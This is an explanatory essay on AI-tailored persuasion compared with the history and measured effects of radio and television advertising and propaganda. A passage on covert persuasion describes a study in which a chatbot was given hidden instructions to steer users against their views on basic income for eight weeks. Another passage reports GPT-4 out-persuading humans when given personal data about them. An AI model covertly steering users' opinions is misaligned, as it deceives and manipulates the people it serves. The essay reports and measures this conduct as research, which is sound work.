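# Mass-customised advertising and propaganda made with generative AI, compared with radio and television advertising

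## What is mass-customised persuasion, and how are its effects measured?

Mass-customised persuasion means producing many versions of a persuasive message, each fitted to one person or a small group, and delivering them to a mass audience. A door-to-door salesman can adjust his pitch to each customer, but he reaches one household at a time. Radio and television reached millions of households with a single pitch. Generative AI, software that produces text, speech, pictures and video on request, makes it possible to adjust the pitch as a salesman does while reaching as many people as a broadcaster.

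In October 1952 American television stations began showing a one-minute cartoon for Dwight D. Eisenhower's presidential campaign. Rosser Reeves, an advertising executive, had convinced Eisenhower that short advertisements during popular programmes such as *I Love Lucy* would reach more voters than any other kind, according to the Museum of the Moving Image's *The Living Room Candidate* (2022). One episode of *I Love Lucy* drew 44 million viewers the following January. The cartoon, transcribed on the museum's *Ike for President* page, had the same words for every viewer: "You like Ike, I like Ike, everybody likes Ike". It showed farmers, bankers, nurses and cowboys marching in a parade, but had no separate message for any of them.

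Seventy years later, the online used-car dealer Carvana (2023) announced that it had sent its customers videos about the day they got their cars. Machine-learning software made each video different, using the date, the place, the car's specifications and some cultural references. Lippincott (2024), a consultancy, put the number of videos at more than 1.3 million. The recipients had already bought their cars, so the videos were more like thank-you cards than sales pitches. The same method could be used to describe a product or a candidate differently to each of a million people, giving each a reason to buy or vote.

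### Choosing the audience, changing the message, holding a conversation

Three practices often go under one name, although their costs differ and their effects may too.

Microtargeting means using personal data to choose which narrow group or person receives which message. A campaign that shows a film about farm subsidies only to farmers is microtargeting, even if every farmer sees the same film. Television allowed a coarse version of this. Eisenhower's staff planned to run the cartoon unchanged five or six times a night in selected areas. Tailoring means changing the content of the message to fit what the sender knows or guesses about the recipient, whereas a generic message is the same for everyone. In a conversation, a chatbot can adapt its message to what the person has just typed, even if it knew nothing about them at the start.

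Researchers do not use terms consistently. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) use "microtargeting" to mean tailoring messages to an individual or a group, as do other authors. A headline about microtargeting may therefore be about who saw a message, what it contained, or both.

An experiment can measure the effects of tailoring and conversation separately. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 3,700 Americans to several groups. One study was about immigration and the other about the place of teachers' own political views in the classroom. GPT-4, a large language model (an AI system trained on text that can write and converse on request), wrote some participants a single generic message and others a single message tailored to their answers at the start of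 the survey. Two further groups had a six-turn conversation with the model, which either argued directly or conducted a "motivational interview", drawing out the person's own reasons for changing position. The researchers checked that the core arguments were much the same in every group, so that a difference in results could not come from one group hearing better arguments. All four treatments moved opinion, by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation did clearly better than the generic message. The studies were large enough to detect differences of two points or more, but could have missed smaller ones.

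### Advertising and propaganda

Advertising is paid communication meant to sell something, and it usually names the seller. Propaganda is organised communication by a state, party or cause meant to shape beliefs or conduct, and it can be true or false, open or covert. The Eisenhower cartoon was both. It opened with a notice that it was a paid political announcement from Citizens for Eisenhower, and Adlai Stevenson, the opposing candidate, complained that Eisenhower was "selling the presidency like cereal". Jacqueline Cochran, the campaign aide who proposed the cartoon, thought it could be "the greatest piece of propaganda in this whole campaign".

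Advertising and propaganda share most of their methods, such as paying to reach people, repeating a name and testing several versions of a message. But an advertiser needs the public to remember the brand, while a propagandist may prefer that nobody knows who is behind the message. Their effects are also measured differently. A business can check its sales records, but ballots are secret, so researchers studying political campaigns mostly have to ask people what they think and how they intend to vote.

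### Random assignment and the size of an effect

Comparing people who saw a message with people who did not is a poor way to measure its effect. Stevenson's half-hour television speeches drew huge audiences, but probably mostly of people already committed to him. A survey would have found far more support for him among viewers than non-viewers, even if the speeches had changed nobody's mind.

Random assignment removes this problem. If chance alone decides who gets the message, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so any later difference between them beyond chance variation is caused by the message. The persuasive effect is that difference in average attitude or behaviour, usually expressed in percentage points.

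Suppose researchers show a message to 10,000 people and withhold it from another 10,000. Afterwards 5,400 of the first group support a policy and 5,000 of the second do. Support is 54 per cent against 50, so the persuasive effect is four percentage points. Chance could account for about 1.4 points either way. With only 1,000 people in each group the margin would be about 4.4 points, wider than the effect itself, and small studies of persuasion often run into exactly this trouble. (A related figure, the persuasion rate, counts only people whom the message reached and who did not already agree.)

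Advertisers also use the click-through rate, which is the share of impressions that lead to a click. An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one person. Clicks are plentiful and can be counted immediately, but many don't lead to a sale, and some people who click and buy would have bought anyway. Comparing purchases between randomly chosen groups is a stronger measure. *Personalized AI video ads drew more clicks in a WhatsApp experiment* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a test by Anuj Kapoor and Madhav Kumar with more than 21,000 customers of an Indian online retailer. Personalised AI-made videos drew more clicks than personalised images or a generic video, but Nordqvist noted that this does not establish that they increased completed sales.

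### Receiving a message and accepting it

A message changes a person's mind only if they receive it and then accept it. The political scientist John Zaller drew this distinction, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI. As a rough rule, the effect on a population is the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the average effect on those who do. If the four-point message above reaches a quarter of its target population, it moves that population by one point on average.

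Most research on AI persuasion consists of survey experiments, in which recruited participants have to see a message and then answer questions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), for example, participants had to stay on the page with the video or chatbot for at least 30 seconds before they could move on. This design is good for testing whether an argument works on people who hear it, but because every participant has to see the message, it measures only acceptance. In a field experiment, run in a real market or campaign, people can skip the message, scroll past it or switch it off, so the result reflects both whether they see it and whether they accept it.

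Finding people to talk to a chatbot can cost far more than running it. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on social-media advertisements inviting people to talk politics with a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. That is about $3.63 per conversation, compared with about five cents to run the model. The researchers also asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an effect found in a survey experiment would remain in an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 per cent, but guesses ranged from 1 to 60, so even specialists have little idea how much to discount survey results.

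*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared forced and ordinary exposure within a single sample. The researchers built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one conversation, inside a survey, in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. That conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of covert argument moved it by one point, with a margin of error that included zero.

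The covert chatbot often failed to raise its topic, basic income, and had little effect on people when it did. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the topic, although the researchers had chosen it for its connection with everyday talk about jobs and money and had added features to the platform to bring it up. On a more sensitive three-question index, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers spread). Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36, so most of the gap remains even among people whom the covert message reached. A passing remark in a chat about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.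 The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

The experiment could overstate or understate how persuasive a covert chatbot can be. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views, both of which should have helped the chatbot. But they also gave it deliberately restrained instructions and no extra training in persuasion. A less cautious operator might be more persuasive, at greater risk of discovery.

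### Decay

The measured effect also depends on how long after the message people are questioned. In a survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot conversation raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by about 13 points immediately afterwards and about five points five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case had about the same effect at both times. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot's favourable account of social media had an effect of 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later.

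The effect of this kind of persuasion fades but doesn't disappear, so a measurement taken minutes after exposure will overstate how much a message affects a vote or a purchase a month later. Repeating the message might make up for the loss, but the weekly surveys during the eight weeks of covert persuasion showed no clear sign that the effect was building up.

### Why ratings of persuasiveness mislead

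Asking people how convincing a message seems is much cheaper than measuring whether it changed their minds, and many studies of language models have taken this approach. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, lists perceived persuasiveness among the common stand-ins for attitude change and warns that readers can rate a message highly without changing their own position. Chen and colleagues criticised OpenAI for relying mainly on raters' impressions in its 2024 risk assessment of the o1 model. They drew on a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58 per cent of pairs, which is not significantly better than chance.

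Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), however, concluded that ratings are useful for planning campaigns. In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, they pooled 40 results and found a correlation of .41 between ratings and attitudes. But such correlations are calculated across people, while a planner needs to compare messages. For example, message A might get an average rating of 7 out of 10 and move opinion by two points, while message B gets 6 and moves it by four. Ratings and attitudes could still correlate within each audience if the people who gave higher ratings also shifted more, but a planner who went by the ratings would pick the less persuasive message.

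Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, participants in *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* rated several short messages as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages by random assignment. All four raised people's intentions to follow health guidance compared with no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health notice across three studies.

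A better guide is to assign people to messages at random and then ask about their own attitudes. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A survey experiment can therefore help to pick the better of two messages, even when it exaggerates how much either would affect people in ordinary life.

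### Two expectations

Some expect tailoring at scale to be a new kind of power. Salvi and colleagues argue that profiling people and writing to suit them used to be laborious, but that language models can now do it easily and cheaply. In their experiment, 900 people held short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had six facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent agreed more with its side afterwards were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people. (An increase of that size in the odds would turn a 50 per cent chance into a 64 per cent chance.) Without those facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over a human.

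The rival expectation is that tailoring adds little to an ordinary mass message. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 variations in how to present an argument, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. On average, these choices made little difference. But a version that makes no difference on average might still suit some people and put off others, and tailoring is an attempt to tell them apart. The results from Argyle and colleagues suggest that this is hard, at least for a model working from survey answers.

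The dispute is over the gain from tailoring, which is the extra effect a tailored message has compared with the best generic one. Even a gain of one percentage point across a million voters would win 10,000 more people than the best generic message, which could be enough to decide a close election.

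## How did advertising come to pay for radio and television?

Early in 1921 nobody was sure that radio would send one message to everyone. Walter Gifford, a vice-president of the telephone company AT&T, imagined people ringing up a radio station to give their own talks to anyone with a receiver. *Commercial Broadcasting Pioneer* (Banning, 1946) reports this in a history of AT&T's New York station by a man who had helped edit the company's magazine. Others hoped for a wireless telephone. Herbert Hoover, who oversaw American radio as Secretary of Commerce, called that "a perfectly hopeless notion" in February 1922, because millions of callers would drown one another out. The conference he had convened reserved person-to-person radio for the military and licensed amateurs, according to *Hoover and the Growth of Radio* (Schwartz, 2026). Everyone else would get broadcasting, in which a few transmitters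 each send the same programme to every receiver in range.

Unlike a telephone company, which can bill the caller, a radio station could not tell who was listening or cut off those who hadn't paid. In July 1921, AT&T's engineers could think of only one way to collect money for broadcasting, which was to sell the equipment. Because AT&T did not sell equipment outside its own telephone system, they advised the company to stay out of broadcasting.

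### Stations that sold something else

Companies that sold radio equipment were already broadcasting. Westinghouse had opened its Pittsburgh station, KDKA, in November 1920, and by early 1922 it was making 25,000 receivers a month. The magazine Radio Broadcast (1922) reported that a Westinghouse representative told Hoover's conference the company had gone into broadcasting "as a sales device". When Hoover asked whether sales would reach a saturation point, the representative said he didn't think so, since car sales had not. Department stores, newspapers, churches and colleges also ran stations, for publicity or goodwill.

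These subsidies had to cover growing costs. AT&T estimated in 1922 that a station cost $10,000 to $15,000 to equip and at least as much each year to run, excluding programmes. Lewis Elton Weeks's thesis on the period notes that performers then began to ask for fees and songwriters for royalties, and that transmitters quickly went out of date. David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) still maintained in 1924 that the makers of radio sets would pay for it all, but a writer in *Radio Broadcast* pointed out that a household bought a set once and then listened for years without paying the manufacturer anything more.

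### AT&T rents out a transmitter

By the end of 1921 Gifford favoured a different plan. AT&T would build a station and rent it by the hour, much as it leased long-distance lines to newspapers and banks. It called this "toll broadcasting". More than sixty businesses and institutions had asked AT&T for transmitters to use in New York City, where about fifteen stations already shared a single wavelength, so there was a good case for sharing a transmitter too.

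The station, soon known as WEAF, opened in the summer of 1922 and got its first customer a month later. AT&T charged $50 for 15 minutes in the evening, a price so low that businesses doubted the service was worth much, and later raised it. The Saturday Evening Post's *Making Radio Pay* (2024) reports that the Queensboro Corporation, a property company, bought ten minutes on the afternoon of 28 August for $50. Historians usually call this the first radio commercial, although a few small stations may have sold time earlier.

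*History of Radio to 1926* (Archer, 1938) printed the script. A Mr Blackwell began by talking about the novelist Nathaniel Hawthorne, after whom the company had named its new block of flats. He then urged listeners to "get away from the solid masses of brick" and live near gardens, twenty minutes by subway from the business district. He gave no price, because AT&T did not allow advertisers to mention prices or describe packages. Banning says that the company reported sales of several thousand dollars from its series of talks. Even so, after two months WEAF had sold only three hours of airtime for $550.

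AT&T had also expected its customers to bring the programmes. But people did not buy radios to hear advertisements for flats, and the station needed an audience before its airtime was worth buying. So AT&T put on music and talks at its own expense, using singers and pianists from its own offices on the first evening. Broadcasters called these unsponsored programmes "sustaining". By the end of 1923 some 250 firms and individuals had bought time on WEAF, but the station was more than $100,000 short of covering its costs for the year.

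### Objections, and the British alternative

Much of the early hostility to radio advertising came from trades that stood to gain from it. *Printers' Ink*, the leading advertising journal, warned in April 1922 that "the family circle is not a public place" and that advertising should not enter it uninvited. It argued that newspaper readers could turn the page, while radio listeners had to hear the advertisement or switch off. The *Radio Dealer*, a magazine for shops that sold radios, urged its readers to petition Congress.

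Hoover agreed with them. In 1922 he found it "inconceivable" that so useful a service should be "drowned in advertising chatter", and in 1924 he called direct advertising "the quickest way to kill broadcasting". But he also opposed funding radio through an annual fee on every receiver. He thought the fee would be too hard to collect, and he disliked any arrangement that gave the government influence over programmes. Dempsey, in *The American System*, went through the letters in Hoover's archive and found several from listeners that proposed a fee and none that opposed it.

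Broadcasters compromised on "indirect" advertising, in which a sponsor paid for an hour of music and the announcer named the sponsor without trying to sell anything. Hoover had more or less accepted this by 1925. In a survey that year by Atwater Kent, about three-quarters of the listeners who replied did not think there was too much advertising on the air. Atwater Kent was not neutral, since it made radio sets and sponsored programmes, but the revolt that Hoover had predicted never happened.

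Britain had the same technology but chose to fund broadcasting through a licence fee. Prosser (2018), in *Marconi Proposes*, argues that officials made this choice partly by misdescribing America. In the spring of 1922 there was little or no advertising on American stations, and WEAF had yet to open. But Sir Henry Norman, the MP who chaired the government's committee on wireless, turned Hoover's warning into a report of fact, telling readers of *The Times* that American companies were already sending out a mass of "advertising chatter". The Post Office ruled out advertising and called the manufacturers together on 18 May. Godfrey Isaacs of the Marconi Company told them that sales of sets would not pay for programmes for ever, and proposed a single broadcaster that they would own jointly. Another manufacturer, Hugo Hirst, suggested giving it some of the ten-shilling fee that the Post Office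 charged for a receiving licence. The broadcaster became the British Broadcasting Company, the first BBC.

The British licence fee was as awkward to collect as Hoover had feared. The Postmaster-General told Parliament that the Post Office had issued about 123,000 licences by April 1923, while the BBC estimated that another 200,000 people were listening without one (Hansard, 1923). Many of them had built their own sets and could not get a licence under the existing rules. Britain kept the fee, and British broadcasting carried no advertisements until a commercial television channel opened in 1955.

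### Sponsors and networks

The first big sponsored programme in America was *The Eveready Hour*, which began on WEAF around the end of 1923. Its sponsor, the National Carbon Company, made Eveready batteries, and radio sets needed batteries. The company's advertising agency, N. W. Ayer, persuaded it to pay for an hour of music, drama and talk. At first the performers travelled to other cities to repeat the show at local stations, and Banning reports that battery sales rose wherever they appeared. Sales would probably have risen anyway, as more households bought radios.

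Telephone lines made the travelling unnecessary. In January 1923 AT&T sent a three-hour programme by telephone line from New York to a station in Boston, in a test that reportedly cost $25,000. By 1926 an advertiser could buy an evening hour on 17 stations at once for $4,080. AT&T sold its broadcasting business to RCA that year for $1 million, and RCA used it to set up the National Broadcasting Company (NBC). A rival network, CBS, soon followed.

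The limits on advertising then disappeared one at a time. In 1930 NBC's president told a Senate committee that he opposed direct advertising, by which he meant stating prices. A year later NBC allowed advertisements to state prices too. By Dempsey's account, radio advertising brought in $100 million in 1930, or about $7 for each household with a set. The British licence fee, by comparison, was worth about $2.50.

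For the next twenty years, sponsors or their agencies hired the writers and actors, produced the shows and rented an hour or a quarter of an hour from the network to broadcast them. The J. Walter Thompson agency made a variety show with the singer Rudy Vallée for Fleischmann's Yeast. Procter & Gamble used the daytime serial *Ma Perkins* to sell Oxydol washing powder, and serials of this kind became known as soap operas. Their sponsors expected housewives to be listening. Sponsors could roughly choose an audience by choosing the programme and the hour, but everyone who tuned in heard the same sales pitch.

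### Television and the short spot

Bulova, a watch company, ran what is generally counted as the first legal television commercial on 1 July 1941, before a baseball game. It showed viewers in New York a clock face over a map of the United States, and is usually said to have cost $9. Only a few thousand sets could have picked it up. Wartime controls soon halted the production of sets for civilians, and in 1946 only 8,000 American households had television, according to the Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets*.

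Television then spread much faster than radio had. The percentages below come from another Census Bureau table, *Selected Communications Media* (2003).

| Year | Households with radio | Households with television |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 39% | – |
| 1940 | 73% | – |
| 1950 | 91% | 9% |
| 1955 | 94% | 64.5% |
| 1960 | 94% | 87.1% |

The earliest radio figures are unreliable. The Census Bureau series has 60,000 households with radio in 1922, but Hoover's department estimated in February of that year that more than 600,000 people had sets (Wilhelm, 1922, *Wanted*). By either figure, radio took close to twenty years to reach three-quarters of American homes, while television took about ten from the end of the Second World War. Advertisers spent more as the audience grew. The McCann-Erickson agency estimated that they spent roughly $170 million on American television in 1950 and a little over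 $1 billion in 1955.

Television began with radio's system of a single sponsor for each programme, as in *Texaco Star Theater*. But cameras, scenery and costumes made an hour of television much more expensive than an hour of radio, and few companies could afford to sponsor a weekly show alone. Pat Weaver, an executive at NBC, proposed that the network produce programmes itself and sell minutes in each one to many advertisers, as a magazine publisher sells pages. NBC's morning show *Today* worked this way from 1952. Advertisers could now spread their budgets over several programmes instead of depending on the success of one.

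The quiz-show scandals probably hastened a change that was already under way. Revlon, a cosmetics company, had great success sponsoring *The $64,000 Question* from 1955, and other sponsors wanted quiz shows of their own. Some producers rigged the games to keep popular contestants on the air. In November 1959 Charles Van Doren, the star of *Twenty-One*, admitted to a congressional subcommittee that a producer had given him questions and answers in advance. The networks responded by taking control of programmes from sponsors and their agencies. They also had a financial interest in doing so, and rising costs had already weakened the old system. By the later 1960s most advertisers were buying spots of a minute or less.

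### Selling candidates

The short spot also suited politicians. Besides the cartoon, Eisenhower's 1952 campaign ran a series of spots written by Rosser Reeves called *Eisenhower Answers America*, in which ordinary people asked questions and Eisenhower answered in a sentence or two. He recorded about forty answers in one day, and only afterwards did the film crew find people to read out the questions. Eisenhower had never met the people he appeared to be talking to, and every viewer saw the same exchange. About a third of American households had a television at the start of 1952.

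Despite Stevenson's complaint about selling candidates like cereal, the Democrats made their own short spots when he ran again in 1956. Some replayed Eisenhower's promises from 1952 and mocked them.

By 1964 television was in 92 per cent of homes. On 7 September President Lyndon Johnson's campaign showed a one-minute film in which a small girl counts the petals she is pulling from a daisy. A man's voice then counts down, a nuclear explosion fills the screen, and Johnson says in a voiceover that people must love each other or die. The film never mentions his opponent, Barry Goldwater, but Goldwater's remarks about nuclear weapons were already so notorious that viewers could make the connection themselves. The campaign paid to show "Daisy" only once, but news programmes then repeated it for free.

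### One film, many viewers

A broadcast advertiser pays to make the advertisement (the "creative", in the trade) and for the time to show it. The cost of making it is the same whether a thousand people watch or ten million. If a film costs $20,000 to make and ten million households see it, the production cost is a fifth of a cent per household. Making a separate film for each of a hundred equal groups, at the same price per film, would raise that to 20 cents, and each film would still have to suit 100,000 households. It made more sense to spend the money on one good film and show it to everybody.

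Airtime was scarce as well as expensive. In 1952 the United States had only 108 commercial television stations. National campaigns had to go through a handful of networks, which could refuse advertisements. Only large companies, major political parties and wealthy causes could afford the networks' prices. Groups without that much money had already been losing their place on the radio. The number of non-profit radio stations, many of them run by colleges, fell from more than 200 in 1927 to 65 in 1934, as regulators moved channels and broadcasting hours to other stations.

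## How far did radio and television change what people bought and believed?

After the First World War, many people in Europe and America thought that propaganda could make the public believe almost anything. Governments on both sides had used it heavily, and Lasswell (1927), in *Propaganda Technique in the World War*, wrote of people vexed at "the unknown cunning which seems to have duped and degraded them". Radio seemed to make propaganda even stronger. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio.

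On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast the American radio play *The War of the Worlds* as a string of news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey, and the reaction seemed to prove radio's power over its listeners. *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, by Lowery and De Fleur, puts the audience at several million and the number of frightened listeners at about one million. Even by those figures, most of the audience kept calm. The best-known study of the panic, led by Hadley Cantril at Princeton, relied largely on interviews with 135 listeners, 107 of whom the researchers had picked because the play had badly frightened them.

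### An election in Ohio

Two years later the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the presidential campaign between Franklin Roosevelt, who was seeking a third term, and Wendell Willkie. They interviewed a panel of 600 residents seven times between May and November 1940. To check whether the repeated interviews were changing people's minds, they also interviewed three similar groups of 600 once each, and found little sign of such an effect.

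Very few people changed sides late in the campaign. In *The People's Choice*, Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet compared what 483 panel members said in October they would do with what they did in November, and 418 had done as they said. Of the 396 who had named a party in October, only 11 voted for the other one. Six people who had not planned to vote turned out for Willkie, and all six said a Republican campaign worker had called on them at the last moment. Personal contact seemed to change more minds than radio or newspapers.

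This and later work led to the theory of a "two-step flow". According to the theory, as Gitlin explains it in *Media Sociology*, media messages reach most people through "opinion leaders", acquaintances who follow the news and pass on their own version of it. By 1960 many scholars believed that the mass media mostly strengthen opinions people already hold and rarely change them, which became known as the "minimal effects" view.

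The Ohio study could not show that broadcasts had no effect. Both candidates were on the radio, so the effects of their speeches may have cancelled out, or the speeches may have stopped supporters from drifting away. Anyone in the county could hear both candidates, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. By October, most people the campaign was going to persuade had probably made up their minds.

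### Comparing places with and without a signal

Economists have since found comparison groups in places that a broadcast did not reach. People choose what to listen to, but whether a town can receive a station depends partly on its distance from the transmitter and on the hills in between, which have little to do with the townspeople's opinions. If otherwise similar towns with and without reception voted alike before the broadcasts and differently afterwards, the broadcasts are a likely cause.

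Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used this method to test Goebbels's claim. They estimated signal strength in more than 900 German districts from the transmitters' location and power. Until 1929, German radio carried almost no politics. Then the government began using it to defend its policies and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party took control of the stations, and he spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

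In 1928, when radio was still neutral, reception made no significant difference to the Nazi vote in otherwise similar districts. By September 1930 the vote had grown more slowly where reception was good, but between November 1932 and March 1933 it grew faster there. Districts near a transmitter also differed in other ways, such as being more urban, and the researchers adjusted for this. Such differences could explain both results only if they favoured the Nazis' opponents in 1930 and the Nazis in 1933.

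The researchers estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2, and 41.0 per cent in March 1933 instead of 43.9. The 2.9 points in 1933 were about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous election. The Nazis also arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings during that campaign. So radio helped them in 1933, but Goebbels was exaggerating. For more than three years before Hitler became chancellor, radio had mostly reduced support for the Nazis.

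Later in the decade, the effect of Nazi radio depended on who was listening. On average, towns with better reception had more deportations of Jews, which at that time mostly followed denunciations by other Germans. The effect was largest in towns with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers judged partly by whether the town had a pogrom during the Black Death of 1348–50. In towns with a sizeable Jewish community but no such history, better reception went with fewer deportations, apparently because the propaganda put listeners off.

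### The persuasion rate

A broadcast may barely move a region's vote because it persuades few of its listeners or because few people listen. To tell these apart, researchers calculate the persuasion rate among listeners who did not already agree:

persuasion rate = (difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure) × 1 ÷ (1 − share already convinced)

Suppose a party wins 52 per cent of the vote in towns that receive a station and 50 per cent in similar towns that do not, a gap of two points. If the share of people who listen to the station is 20 points higher in the towns that receive it, the party gains one vote for every ten extra listeners (2 ÷ 20 = 0.10). But half of those listeners would have voted for the party anyway, so the station could persuade only the other half. Dividing 0.10 by 0.5 gives a persuasion rate of 20 per cent.

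The estimated persuasion rate depends heavily on the audience figures. If the exposure gap in this example were 10 points instead of 20, the same votes would imply a rate of 40 per cent.

Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, started in 1996, and by the 2000 election only some local cable companies carried it. *The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared how the vote had changed in towns with and without the channel. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where it was available. From this, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated that Fox News had persuaded between 3 and 28 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the audience was measured. In a later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, they gave 4 to 8 per cent as their main estimate.

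The evidence for an effect on the vote itself is stronger. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used different data and found an effect of about the same size for 2000. They calculated that it grew between 2000 and 2008 as the channel gained viewers and became more conservative.

Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest with a weekly radio programme, had a larger effect in the 1930s. He supported Roosevelt at first but turned against him before the 1936 election, when about 30 million people listened to Coughlin each week. Wang's *Media, pulpit, and populist persuasion* found that Roosevelt lost votes where people could hear Coughlin better, especially among Catholics, and that the effect outlasted the programme. Sciencenews.dk's *Tianyi Wang*, a profile that includes Wang's own summary, puts the loss at about two percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. Wang told the American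 Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that Coughlin's persuasion rate was about 28 per cent, compared with 6 to 20 per cent in most studies of news media.

The table shows these estimates alongside those Adena and colleagues calculated for German radio and one they quote for an independent Russian television channel.

| Broadcast | Message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| German radio, September 1930 | Don't vote for extremists | 36.8% |
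| German radio, March 1933 | Vote for the Nazis | 9.8% |
| Father Coughlin, 1936 | Don't vote for Roosevelt | about 28% |
| Russian channel, 1999 | Don't vote for the government party | 65% |
| Fox News, 2000 | Vote Republican | 3–28% |

These rates are rough. The German figures, for instance, assume that four voters listened to each licensed radio. The three highest single figures are for messages against a party or candidate, which succeed more easily because a listener can comply by voting for anyone else or by staying at home. Researchers also tend to study notorious broadcasters, so the list probably overstates how persuasive the average station is.

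### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used uneven radio reception to estimate how much broadcasts contributed to the 1994 Rwandan genocide. The station RTLM urged Rwandans to attack the Tutsi minority, but hills blocked its signal in some villages and not in others close by. Using village-level data, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly a tenth of the violence, to the broadcasts. More of the militia violence came from people in neighbouring villages joining in than from the broadcasts' direct effect where reception was good.

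The main criticism of this estimate is that it measures who could receive RTLM, not who listened to it. A village might have had a clear signal but few working radios, while people in a village with poor reception might have gone elsewhere to listen. If these mismatches were random, they would usually make the effect of listening look smaller than it was. They would be a more serious problem if they followed a pattern, for example if good reception went with better roads, which could also have helped militias to reach a village. Researchers can adjust for differences they know about, but judging what they have missed takes close knowledge of how Rwandans used radio. The figure of a tenth is therefore much less certain than the general finding that the broadcasts made the violence worse.

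### Political commercials

A commercial is much shorter than a radio programme, and campaigns can sometimes choose at random where to show it. In early 2006 the re-election campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let the political scientists Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw randomly assign about $2 million of television and radio advertising. They randomly chose when to start the television advertisements in each media market (the area served by a group of local stations) and how many to run. Meanwhile, interviewers telephoned about 1,000 registered voters a day to ask how they would vote.

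A week of the heaviest advertising, enough for the average viewer to see about ten spots, raised Perry's support by nearly five points, but almost none of that gain remained a week later. J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary from a research centre that promotes randomised trials, calls the effects "strong but short-lived". The advertisements seem to have brought Perry to mind for a few days without giving people a lasting reason to support him. On this evidence, advertising in January does little to help a candidate in a November election.

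In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested whether political advertising, whose average effects are small, has large effects in particular circumstances. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people, using 49 real advertisements. Each week they randomly assigned participants to watch either campaign advertisements or an unrelated commercial, such as one for car insurance, and then questioned them.

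On average, an advertisement changed a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The effects were similar for attacks and positive messages, for candidates and outside groups, and for Democrats, Republicans and independents. If an advertisement had worked very well on one large group and badly on another, an experiment of this size should have picked it up. (The implications for targeting depend on how well a sender can identify smaller groups.)

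As in other survey experiments, participants had to watch the ads and were questioned soon afterwards, which probably made the effects look larger than they would be in ordinary life. But each experiment tested only one or two showings, while voters in a contested state may see the same ad dozens of times.

Spenkuch and Toniatti, in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, measured the combined effect of repeated political advertising on votes. Under American broadcasting rules, the local stations a household receives depend largely on its county's media market. Neighbouring counties may therefore see very different numbers of political advertisements if campaigns are spending heavily in only one of their markets. The researchers compared such counties in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. An increase of one standard deviation in a party's advertising advantage widened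 its lead in the vote by about half a percentage point.

Researchers disagree about how television advertising affects election results. Spenkuch and Toniatti found almost no effect on total turnout, but their evidence suggests that advertising changes which party's supporters vote. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw also compared places on either side of television market borders, in contests from the presidency down to state treasurer. According to the abstract in Election Law Blog's *New in APSR from Sides, Vavreck, and Warshaw*, advertising works mainly by persuading voters, and its effect is much larger in lower-level contests than in presidential ones. Voters know a great deal about presidential candidates by November, but a commercial may be all they hear about a candidate for treasurer.

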